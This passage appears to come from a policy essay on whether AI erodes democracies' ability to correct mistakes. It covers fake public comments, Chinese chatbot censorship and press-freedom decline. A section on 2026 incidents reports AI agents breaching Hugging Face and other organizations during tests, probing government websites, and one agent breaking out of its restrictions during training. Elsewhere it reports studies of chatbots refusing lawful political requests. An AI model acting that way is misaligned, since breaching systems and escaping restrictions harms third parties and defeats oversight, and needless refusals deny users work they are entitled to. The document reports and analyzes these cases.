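Steven Adler and colleagues (2024) proposed a stronger protection called personhood credentials. A trusted organization, such as a government office, would check that someone is a real person and issue them one digital credential. The holder could then prove cryptographically to a website that the credential is valid and has not been used there before, without revealing whose it is. The agency would receive at most one comment per credential and learn no names. But people could sell or lend their credentials, and a government that issued them could refuse them to its critics or create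 extra ones for its supporters.

### Random samples of citizens

Fake respondents cannot volunteer for a sample that the pollster selects. Westwood thinks polls using random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune to his attack. With 1,000 respondents, such a poll has a margin of error of about three percentage points, if those who answer resemble those who do not. But few people answer. The Pew Research Center reported that the response rate to its telephone polls had fallen to 6 percent by 2018.

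Random samples also miss rare harms. If the software wrongly rejected 5,000 people in a state with five million adults, a poll of 1,000 would include only one of them on average. The pollster would also have to know about the problem to ask about it. Polls cannot fully replace letters, because letters can alert officials to something that nobody in government is looking for.

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group hears evidence and discusses an issue before making recommendations. This gives officials a considered opinion instead of a quick survey answer. But Enríquez and colleagues note that assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members and are expensive to run, so governments can use them for a few important questions but not every faulty program.

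### AI that summarizes or mediates

Officials can also use AI to handle the large number of messages. The British housing ministry supported a pilot of AI tools that group and summarize responses to local development plans (MHCLG, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026). Planners need help because new rules require several rounds of consultation within a 30-month process, and more residents are using AI to draft their responses (RTPI, *Are we consulting with people*).

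A summary may omit what officials most need to know. Zhu and others (2025), cited by Enríquez and colleagues, found that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the responses. In the welfare case, one caseworker's explanation of the software fault could be more useful than a thousand angry letters, but a summary of common themes might leave it out. Officials would need a separate list of unusual claims and someone assigned to read it.

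AI can also help people work out what they agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them, so the system could choose the one with the broadest support. Members criticized the statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

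The experiments measured whether participants liked the statements and whether their views moved closer together, but not whether officials would act on the result. Enríquez and colleagues, who favor AI-assisted deliberation, say the evidence shows that its parts can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they already work reliably in general use. Tessler and colleagues also recruited their own participants, whereas a government that opened such a system to everyone online would again have to work out which participants were real.

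## Does AI weaken autocracies' ability to correct mistakes too?

Even if AI makes democracies worse at correcting mistakes, their advantage over autocracies may not shrink, because autocracies could get worse too. Suppose that before AI a democracy corrects 80 percent of its serious mistakes and an autocracy corrects 30 percent. The table shows three ways AI might change these rates. All the numbers are invented.

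| | Democracy corrects | Autocracy corrects | Democracy's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| AI harms only the democracy | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| AI harms both equally | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| AI harms the democracy and helps the autocracy | 30% | 40% | −10 points |

If AI harms only the democracy's ability to correct mistakes, its advantage over the autocracy shrinks but remains. If AI harms both countries equally, the advantage stays the same, but 130 of their 200 combined mistakes go uncorrected instead of 90. In this example, the advantage reverses only if the democracy's ability to correct mistakes declines greatly and the autocracy's improves.

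Autocracies have less to lose from AI's effects on the press, since AI summaries cannot take advertising income from independent newspapers where none exist. But autocracies also correct some mistakes, using officials' reports, petitions, private opinion surveys and sometimes protests. AI is changing these channels too.

### Why bad news does not reach the ruler

An autocrat needs accurate information, since a famine or a lost war can end his rule. But the people who have it are often afraid to pass it on. A local official may lose his job for reporting a failure, but may escape blame if he hides it until his next promotion. Citizens who complain risk arrest, so many pretend to be content, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification.

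The ruler then learns very little from good news. Suppose he thinks a new policy has an even chance of working, and his officials report success 95 percent of the time when a policy works and 85 percent of the time when it fails. After a report of success, he should raise his estimate only from 50 to 53 percent.

Repression can make this worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models a dictator who represses his opponents. Repressing them removes an immediate threat but gives him more to lose if he falls from power, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty instead of competence. They give him worse advice, and he makes more bad decisions. The model shows how a rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble", but not how often this happens.

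### COVID-19 in China and elsewhere

After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built an online system for reporting diseases so that Beijing would learn of outbreaks quickly. At the end of 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumors. According to *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), local authorities did not use the reporting system and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended. Beijing locked Wuhan down on January 23, 2020. Li died of the disease two weeks later. After a public outcry, the central government sent investigators and the police withdrew the reprimand.

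Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. This supports Rice's use of COVID-19 as her example of a government hiding a mistake. The episode also shows that a reporting system is reliable only if the people who enter the data are honest.

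Comparisons of many countries support her less clearly. Autocracies did better in official figures from the first year. Gabriel Cepaluni, Michael Dorsch and Réka Branyiczki found that more democratic countries had more deaths per person in the early months. In *Curse of Democracy* (2021), Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo concluded that democracy itself caused more deaths and a worse economic slump in 2020.

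Those results depend on governments counting honestly. Mudit Kapoor and colleagues (2020) found that daily figures from autocracies varied suspiciously little around their weekly average, possibly because somebody had smoothed them. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) found a larger gap in autocracies between official COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number.

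The gap between reported and estimated deaths was especially large when China reopened. The government reported about 83,000 COVID-related hospital deaths between early December 2022 and early February 2023. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January alone. Their range was wide (0.7 to 4.4 million), but even the lowest figure is more than eight times the official one.

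Autocracies were therefore less honest, but they did not clearly do worse. Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney (2022) found lower excess mortality in more democratic countries. But Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022), in a *Lancet* study of 177 countries and territories, found no clear link between democracy and infection rates. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Even if Xiao and colleagues are right, China had about 130 excess deaths per 100,000 people in its great wave, while the United States had more than 300 over the whole pandemic.

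Death rates are also a poor measure of error correction. A country may have had few deaths because it is an island, has a young population, or closed its borders early, even if it never noticed and fixed a mistake. The evidence is best on the first two steps of correction, noticing a mistake and publishing it, where autocracies performed worse.

### Machines that learn from censored data

*Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that AI will deepen the autocrat's information problem. Farrell, Newman and Wallace treat every government as a feedback system that adopts policies and then tries to find out whether they worked. Machine learning seems to offer an autocrat that feedback without elections or open debate. Farrell and colleagues think it will mostly return his own beliefs to him, in a loop like this:

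1. The leader's ideology determines what officials ask the system to look for.
2. The system learns from records that those officials produced, such as arrests.
3. Its predictions match what the officials already believed, and look more objective because a computer made them.
4. The officials act on the predictions and so create more records of the same kind.

A police program in a democracy can fall into the same loop, but the people it harms can protest, sue or talk to reporters, with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the software has the same biases as the officials, and few people can safely point this out.

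Censorship distorts the data further. Suppose 10,000 posts mention a welfare agency and 1,000 of them are complaints. If software deletes 90 percent of the complaints, 100 remain among 9,100 posts, and a program that summarizes public opinion for the leadership will report a complaint rate of about 1 percent instead of 10. A ruler who knew how much the software deleted could estimate the original rate, but the officials responsible for the agency have an incentive not to tell him. Even that estimate would leave out complaints that people were too frightened to write.

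The essay came out shortly before ChatGPT, and most of its examples do not involve AI. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, for instance, officials moved villagers into city apartments to meet their targets, and some fell back into poverty. This shows how numerical targets can mislead an autocrat, but the essay was still predicting what AI would add. A government could also break part of the loop by keeping the posts it deletes and analyzing them privately.

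*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes a similar argument with more recent evidence. Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out a limit on searching for dissidents that better software cannot remove. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. A less sensitive setting would reduce false alarms but miss more real threats.

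This arithmetic matters less for a ruler who wants to measure overall discontent. A program that often misjudges individuals can still give a good estimate for a whole province, as long as he knows its error rates. But to learn those rates, he would need to compare the program's guesses with honest answers from some people, and fear keeps people from answering honestly.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss

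Chinese models provide the best evidence on what censorship does to AI. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might threaten the state. Companies must register public services with the internet regulator before launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

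Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew many of the questions from events that censors had removed from social media and from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the other five at most 2.8 percent. Chinese models also sometimes invented answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

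The difference was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so general caution or weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment on newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only whether the request was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. When the requests were in English, the four Chinese models refused 86 percent of those about China, 24 percent of those about the foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about the invented place. One of them, Kimi, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official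 channels.

Chinese censorship of social media used to be more selective. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that could bring people together to act. Tolerating criticism helped leaders see which local officials were failing. The models Liu and colleagues tested partly kept this distinction, refusing 60 percent of requests for help with organizing and 33 percent of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They also refused many requests for help organizing in support of the government. But they refused 42 percent of requests that merely criticized the government, too.

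Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three models always complied, and they correctly labeled 95 percent of the criticism as posing no risk of mobilizing people. Developers may still block too much because a company could be punished for letting a forbidden answer through but isn't punished for an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues conclude that rulers learn less from this kind of control than from the older kind.

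That conclusion goes beyond what they measured. When a chatbot refuses to help a claimant write a complaint, the request still reaches the company's servers, where the government could read it. The ruler might therefore learn of the grievance even though the claimant never sent a complaint. But a claimant who keeps getting refusals may stop asking, and nobody has studied how often this happens.

The difference between countries is also less clear than the main result suggests. American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Liu and colleagues used harmful requests to test whether Chinese models were especially strict about politics in general, but the result was not statistically significant.

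A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but in Chinese, 23 percent of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics and found that it blocked only 12 outright. On many others, it gave an answer that did not match the reasoning it had displayed, especially when the question concerned the Chinese government.

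AI systems that leave out information without saying so could mislead officials as well as citizens. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced that it was using 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek for tasks such as processing official documents. An official who asks such a system why residents are angry may get a fluent answer that omits the main reason. Leaders could order an uncensored version for themselves, but it would recover only what the company had hidden after training, not events that censors had kept out of the training text. Pan and Xu note that information about protests is largely absent from Chinese text online.

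The same censorship reaches users in democracies. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that DeepSeek's R1 model behaves as if censored in several languages, and that models trained on its answers inherit this. American models are affected too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Censorship at home can therefore bias foreign chatbots even if the government doesn't deliberately plant sources, a tactic researchers suspect Russia of using.

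### How AI could help an autocrat

Technology has already helped Beijing catch officials who lied to it. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and many understated it. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that when the central government installed monitors that sent readings automatically, reported levels of soot and dust rose by 35 percent almost at once. Pollution fell substantially over the following years. These monitors did not use AI, but AI could analyze satellite images of crops or records of hospital admissions to reveal problems that local officials conceal, as they did with the outbreak in Wuhan.

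Opinions are harder to measure than air pollution because fear of the government can make people hide them. But an autocrat can try to infer them from what people buy, watch, search for and say in private messages. If this worked, he would get some of the information that a democracy gets from free speech without allowing free speech.

In an August 2025 essay, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consulting firm Eurasia Group, argues that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones (The Jakarta Post, 2025). In 2006 he described the relation between openness and stability as a J-curve, in which a tightly closed country is fairly stable, a country that starts to open up becomes unstable, and a fully open one is the most stable. He expects AI to make both extremes more fragile at first, flattening the J into a shallow U, according to the version of the essay in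 the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). He thinks the balance may shift later, as the technology improves and a few people gain control of the most advanced models.

Bremmer writes about stability, which is different from error correction. China's government survived the famine of 1958–61, so it was stable in his sense, even though it had failed to correct a mistake that killed millions. If AI made every dictatorship secure, democracies could still be better at correcting mistakes.

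The best statistical evidence that AI strengthens an autocracy also concerns stability. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied purchases of facial-recognition software by Chinese police forces. Places with a lot of unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison would make the software look as if it caused protests. To avoid this problem, they identified the weather conditions that made protests more likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, then checked whether those conditions had less effect where police already had more of the software.

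In China, a typical increase in police AI (one standard deviation) reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter, though this estimate is only weakly significant. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras halved the effect, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other government departments did not reduce it, so the result probably does not come from richer or better-run places buying more technology. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

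The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, which may spread these tools to other autocracies.

### Does knowing about discontent lead to correction?

A ruler who learns that people are angry can fix the cause of their anger or suppress them. Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials respond to complaints. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) posted requests for help with welfare benefits on the websites of 2,103 county governments. About a third of the counties replied, and they were considerably more likely to reply when the message threatened collective action, so officials were listening partly because they feared a protest.

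AI that makes protests less likely weakens this motive. Suppose a ruler corrects a mistake only if

p × L > C

Suppose p is the chance that ignoring a mistake leads to serious unrest, L is the harm the unrest would do to the ruler, and C is the harm he would suffer from correcting the mistake. If p is 20 percent, L is 100 and C is 18, he corrects it, because the expected harm from ignoring it is 20. If surveillance cuts p by a quarter, to 15 percent, the expected harm falls to 15 and he leaves the mistake alone, even though in both cases he may know exactly how unhappy people are.

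Protests also alert rulers to problems they did not know about or could previously ignore. In 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks in Henan province planned to demonstrate. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' COVID-19 health codes red, which stopped them from traveling. The public reaction led the authorities to punish several officials, and after a large protest that July, regulators began repaying depositors, starting with those who had the smallest sums. If the red codes had quietly prevented the protests, Beijing might not have acted.

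China's zero-COVID policy ended in a similar way. Lockdowns continued through most of 2022, and in November people in several cities protested with blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to remove. Beijing lifted most restrictions on December 7. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention mounting economic strain, so the protests were probably not the only cause. The government changed the policy but detained some protesters, making it riskier to point out the next mistake.

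AI is therefore more likely to help an autocracy correct mistakes made by subordinates than those made by its leaders. If a county's software wrongly rejected welfare claims, a ruler who discovered this through surveillance would have little reason to protect the county, and he could order payment faster than a democracy's courts would. But a ruler could lose his position by admitting a mistake he has publicly defended. His officials will avoid training an AI system to find it, and he can use AI to suppress the people who complain about it.

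The worst mistakes are often of this second kind, like the policies behind the Chinese famine. A dangerous AI project could become another such mistake. If a national leader had made the project a test of the country's strength, engineers who saw warning signs would have the same reasons to keep quiet as the officials in Wuhan, and monitoring software in their offices would make it harder to warn anyone outside.

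## Would the damage come before the advantage is needed?

Rice's argument could still hold despite serious damage to the press if the damage came late enough. Democracies will need their advantage once AI starts to cause mistakes too serious for a society to leave uncorrected. If the information channels are already too weak by then to help correct those mistakes, democracies will have lost the advantage before they need it. Otherwise, they will have time to correct AI's early mistakes, including the damage to the channels themselves.

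Neither the damage nor the need will arrive on a single day, because damage and mistakes both build up gradually. Repair also takes time, so if a channel takes R years to rebuild and is needed by year N, rebuilding has to start by N − R. For a ten-year rebuild, that means 2018 if the need arises in 2028, and 2040 if it arises in 2050.

### When will serious AI mistakes begin?

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than two decades. Anthropic expects transformative AI, meaning systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. The company uses this date to argue for urgent limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in predicting an early date. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, according to a July 2026 copy of its question list.

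Expert panels give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The definition of general AI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said separately that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

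None of these is a forecast of when the advantage will be needed. An AI system does not have to outperform lawyers and accountants to reject thousands of valid benefit claims, so serious mistakes could come long before general AI. Some of the most dangerous mistakes may require more capable systems, but the mistakes of 2026 were serious enough to partly test the channels.

### How the public learned about AI incidents in 2026

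Between July 11 and 13, 2026, someone broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published detailed reports on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in early September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026).

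Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On July 30 it announced that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

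Companies, not reporters or officials, first made all three cases public. Hugging Face did so within days because it was the victim and had little to lose by complaining. The developers had more to lose, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than three months after the earliest one. The companies were open about what happened, and a Chinese company might not have been free to do the same. But these cases are weak evidence about whether reporters could have uncovered the facts if the companies had kept quiet.

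They also cannot show how many incidents stayed secret, because a company that discovers a breach before its victim does can choose whether to tell anyone. Some laws now limit that choice. California requires large AI developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, and the reports are exempt from public records requests, so officials may learn of an incident that voters never hear about.

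Officials responded more slowly than the companies, and their response was mostly voluntary or incomplete. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

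OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in part of its training. On September 20, another agent broke out of its restrictions during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then paused far more of its work. In terms of the five steps, people noticed and published the mistakes within weeks or months, but the first correction failed to prevent another incident.

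### How weak the channels already are

The two best-known international ratings of press freedom and democracy both show a long decline. Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) gives 180 countries and territories their lowest average score in the index's 25 years. It rates press freedom as "difficult" or "very serious" in 52.2 percent of them, up from 13.7 percent in 2002. Less than 1 percent of the world's people now live where press freedom is "good", down from 20 percent. The organization changed its method in 2022, so comparisons with earlier years are only approximate.

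The United States fell seven places to 64th for press freedom, far below Norway, in first place, but far above China, at 178th. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that American press freedom had already been declining for a decade.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses ratings by thousands of country experts working with V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, found that freedom of expression had worsened over ten years in 44 countries and improved in 11. In 2005 it had worsened in 7 and improved in 25. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, counted 2025 as the 20th consecutive year of global decline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*. Media freedom was among the measures that fell most.

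Rice relies on congressional hearings as well as reporters. On a scale from 0 to 4, V-Dem's experts lowered their rating of how far Congress investigates wrongdoing by the executive branch from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Their rating of Congress's general oversight of the executive branch fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues conclude that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the administration.

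Hawley's investigation shows that a senator will still go after an AI company, but V-Dem's ratings concern a different target, the government. If the government made the mistake, for example by using a surveillance system that flagged innocent people, a Congress controlled by the president's party would have much less reason to hold hearings. Rice's argument is therefore stronger for mistakes made by companies than for those made by an administration that Congress does not want to embarrass.

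Expert ratings have weaknesses too. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) compared them with measures that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. But their measures would miss less visible damage, such as an editor dropping a story to avoid a lawsuit.

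Nobody knows how low a country's score can fall before the country stops correcting serious mistakes, so the ratings cannot be used to predict when that would happen. Hungary shows that a damaged press does not always keep a government in power. V-Dem classes the country as an autocracy that still holds elections, and Viktor Orbán's government had spent years bringing much of the media under friendly owners. Voters still removed it in April 2026. They had lived under its policies for 16 years and, as Popper would have expected, may not have needed reporters to judge them. Voters would have much less evidence from their own lives of a hidden fault in an AI system.

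### What AI adds, and what people can repair

AI cannot have caused most of this decline, because the decline began long before chatbots. The number of countries becoming less democratic peaked at 50 in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and was 44 in 2025. Nord and colleagues warn that later data may raise the recent count. They attribute the American decline mainly to the concentration of power in the presidency.

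Reporters Without Borders blames governments, economic interests and poorly regulated online platforms for the decline in press freedom, and does not mention AI in its announcement. Its legal score, which reflects laws used against journalists, fell in 110 of the 180 countries and territories in a year. The economic score had already reached its lowest point in the 2025 index, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Economic fragility a leading threat* (2025). AI summaries may be adding to this financial pressure, but publishers had already been losing income for two decades.

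The causes matter because they differ in how long they take to reverse. The times in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Damage | Main cause so far | What AI adds | Likely time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms close | Advertising moved online | Fewer visits to news sites | Many years, if ever |
| Governments pressure the press | Politics | Little so far | Two years or more after a change of government |
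| People doubt genuine evidence | Political division and falling trust in the media | Convincing fakes and an excuse for liars | Unknown, probably years |
| Officials cannot recognize real letters | Cheap mass campaigns | Fakes that all look different | Months, using phone checks and random samples |
| Chatbots omit or slant news | Design choices and poor sources | The whole problem | Days to months, if the company cooperates |

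Political pressure can ease fairly quickly. Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression often improves early when a country becomes more democratic again. Guatemala's democracy score fell from 2018 to 2022, began to recover after an election in 2023, and by 2025 was slightly higher than in 2017. Poland's new government began undoing its predecessor's changes after the 2023 election, but the country's score remains below its 2015 level. Zambia regained democracy by 2022, then lost it again as a new government resumed attacks on the media.

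Journalists may keep censoring themselves after legal restrictions ease. Among the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, government censorship had eased in 11, but media self-censorship had eased in only eight. A reporter who has learned to avoid a subject may need years of safety before covering it again.

Closed newsrooms are harder to bring back because no election restores their income. A new outlet needs reporters who know the county's officials, sources who trust them, and enough subscribers to pay them. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted 213 American counties without any local news source in 2025. More than 300 local news outlets had opened in the previous five years, but mostly in metropolitan areas, not in the places that had lost their only paper. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model suggests that even restoring the lost income may not be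 enough.

Trust has proved easier to lose than to regain. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 2025. It rose from 32 to 45 percent between 2016 and 2018, mainly because Democrats trusted the media more during Trump's first term. So trust can recover within two years, but a recovery among one party's supporters may not help reporters persuade the other's.

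How much can be repaired in time depends on which forecast is right. If the advantage is needed in 2028, there is still time to improve chatbots and teach officials to verify their mail, but not to rebuild local reporting. If it is needed around 2050, there is time to rebuild everything, provided that voters and governments want to. Repairing the AI-specific damage that is easiest to fix also depends on a few companies, which can undo the repairs just as easily.

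### Will governments still need to listen?

Even with a free press and an informed public, democracies correct their mistakes only if governments have reasons to respond. Von Knebel (2026) takes up this concern in *Tearing at the Seams*, which reviews research on the conditions that allowed democracies to arise and last, then examines whether those conditions would survive advanced AI.

He argues that rulers shared power largely because it benefited them. They needed willing soldiers for mass armies and educated workers for factories, and extending the vote was one way to get both. Economic growth also narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them. Democracies then lasted partly because they grew faster, won more wars and made better decisions.

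AI could remove each of these reasons. If machines do most of the work and fighting, governments will depend less on citizens, and strikes or refusals to serve could no longer put much pressure on them. If AI's owners also become much richer, they will have more to lose from redistribution and more money to oppose it. Von Knebel considers this combination of automation and inequality the greatest threat to democracy. Newspapers could still expose mistakes and voters could still object, but those in power would have less reason to care.

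He thinks better decision-making is the democratic advantage most likely to disappear. The Soviet Union struggled to process enough information to plan its economy, and AI could let a modern autocracy process far more of it centrally. That would close the gap even if democracies stayed the same. But faster analysis would not stop frightened officials and citizens from hiding the truth.

His historical argument also has gaps. He concentrates on changes that rulers began or helped to bring about and mostly sets revolutions aside, which makes rulers' interests look more important. He acknowledges that research is divided on whether democracies innovate more, and cautions that there have been too few democracies to generalize confidently. He also gives no date for the decline, though he considers large-scale automation particularly likely in the next five to ten years.

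If he is right about that period, early warning matters a great deal. He cites Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021), who found that economic development helps prevent democratic decline from starting but does not help once it has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies in decline avoided breaking down. By V-Dem's measure, democracy in the United States had already begun to decline in 2024, so the country cannot assume its wealth will protect it.

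### Does racing ahead undermine the reason for racing?

On the Stanford Engineering podcast, Rice said she favors light regulation partly because she has confidence in hearings and reporters. If fast, lightly regulated AI deployment weakens them, the policy gradually undermines one reason for it. Each year of deployment would make the next year's mistakes harder to correct, while the case for moving fast would still rest on democracies' past record of correcting mistakes.

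The obvious reply is that slowing down could let an autocracy take the lead, and a democracy with weakened channels may still be better than an autocracy. How much risk is worth taking depends on three quantities. Let S be the number of serious mistakes left uncorrected each year if a democracy leads slowly, F the number if it leads fast, and A the number if an autocracy leads. Slowing down leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected on average if the chance that it hands over the lead is below

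(F − S) / (A − S)

Suppose that slow development causes 10 serious mistakes a year and fast development causes 15. Suppose also that a democracy with healthy channels corrects 70 percent of its mistakes, and an autocracy, which develops fast, corrects 30 percent. Then S is 3 and A is 10.5. If speed does not damage the democracy's channels, F is 4.5, and slowing down is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below 20 percent. If speed lowers the democracy's correction rate to 60 percent, F rises to 6 and the threshold doubles to 40 percent.

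These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what is missing from Rice's argument. Damage to the channels makes it worth accepting a greater risk of losing the lead to protect them, but it does not prove that a democracy should slow down. If speed reduced the democracy's correction rate to 30 percent, leading fast would be no better on this measure than letting the autocracy lead. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores repression and conquest, which are Amodei's main reasons for wanting democracies ahead.

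A larger lead would make slowing down less risky. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to regulate. But a lead would help only if democracies used the extra time to be careful, and a company that is ahead may instead try to get further ahead.

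Rice trusts export controls less. She said on the podcast that they are "only good for a little while" against a country like China, and pointed to the surprise in Washington when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model despite the controls. She wants American models to spread around the world before Chinese ones do, as Huawei's telecommunications equipment did in many countries. If she is right, a democracy has less time to be cautious and is more likely to lose its lead if it slows down.

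The conflict is smaller than either side implies, because a country can develop advanced models quickly without deploying AI everywhere as quickly. The damage to reporting comes partly from search summaries, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who never saw these summaries were just as satisfied with their searches as people who did. Making AI companies pay for new reporting, or limiting summaries of news, would have little direct effect on research into more capable models. But either measure could reduce the income that funds that research, and a company in a close race would have a reason to resist.

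Anthropic also warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. It is mainly concerned about the economy and the security services, where a slow rollout could do real harm. A rule requiring companies to publicly disclose serious AI incidents within days would cause little of that harm, and the 2026 incidents suggest it would help, since Anthropic took more than three months to disclose its earliest breach.
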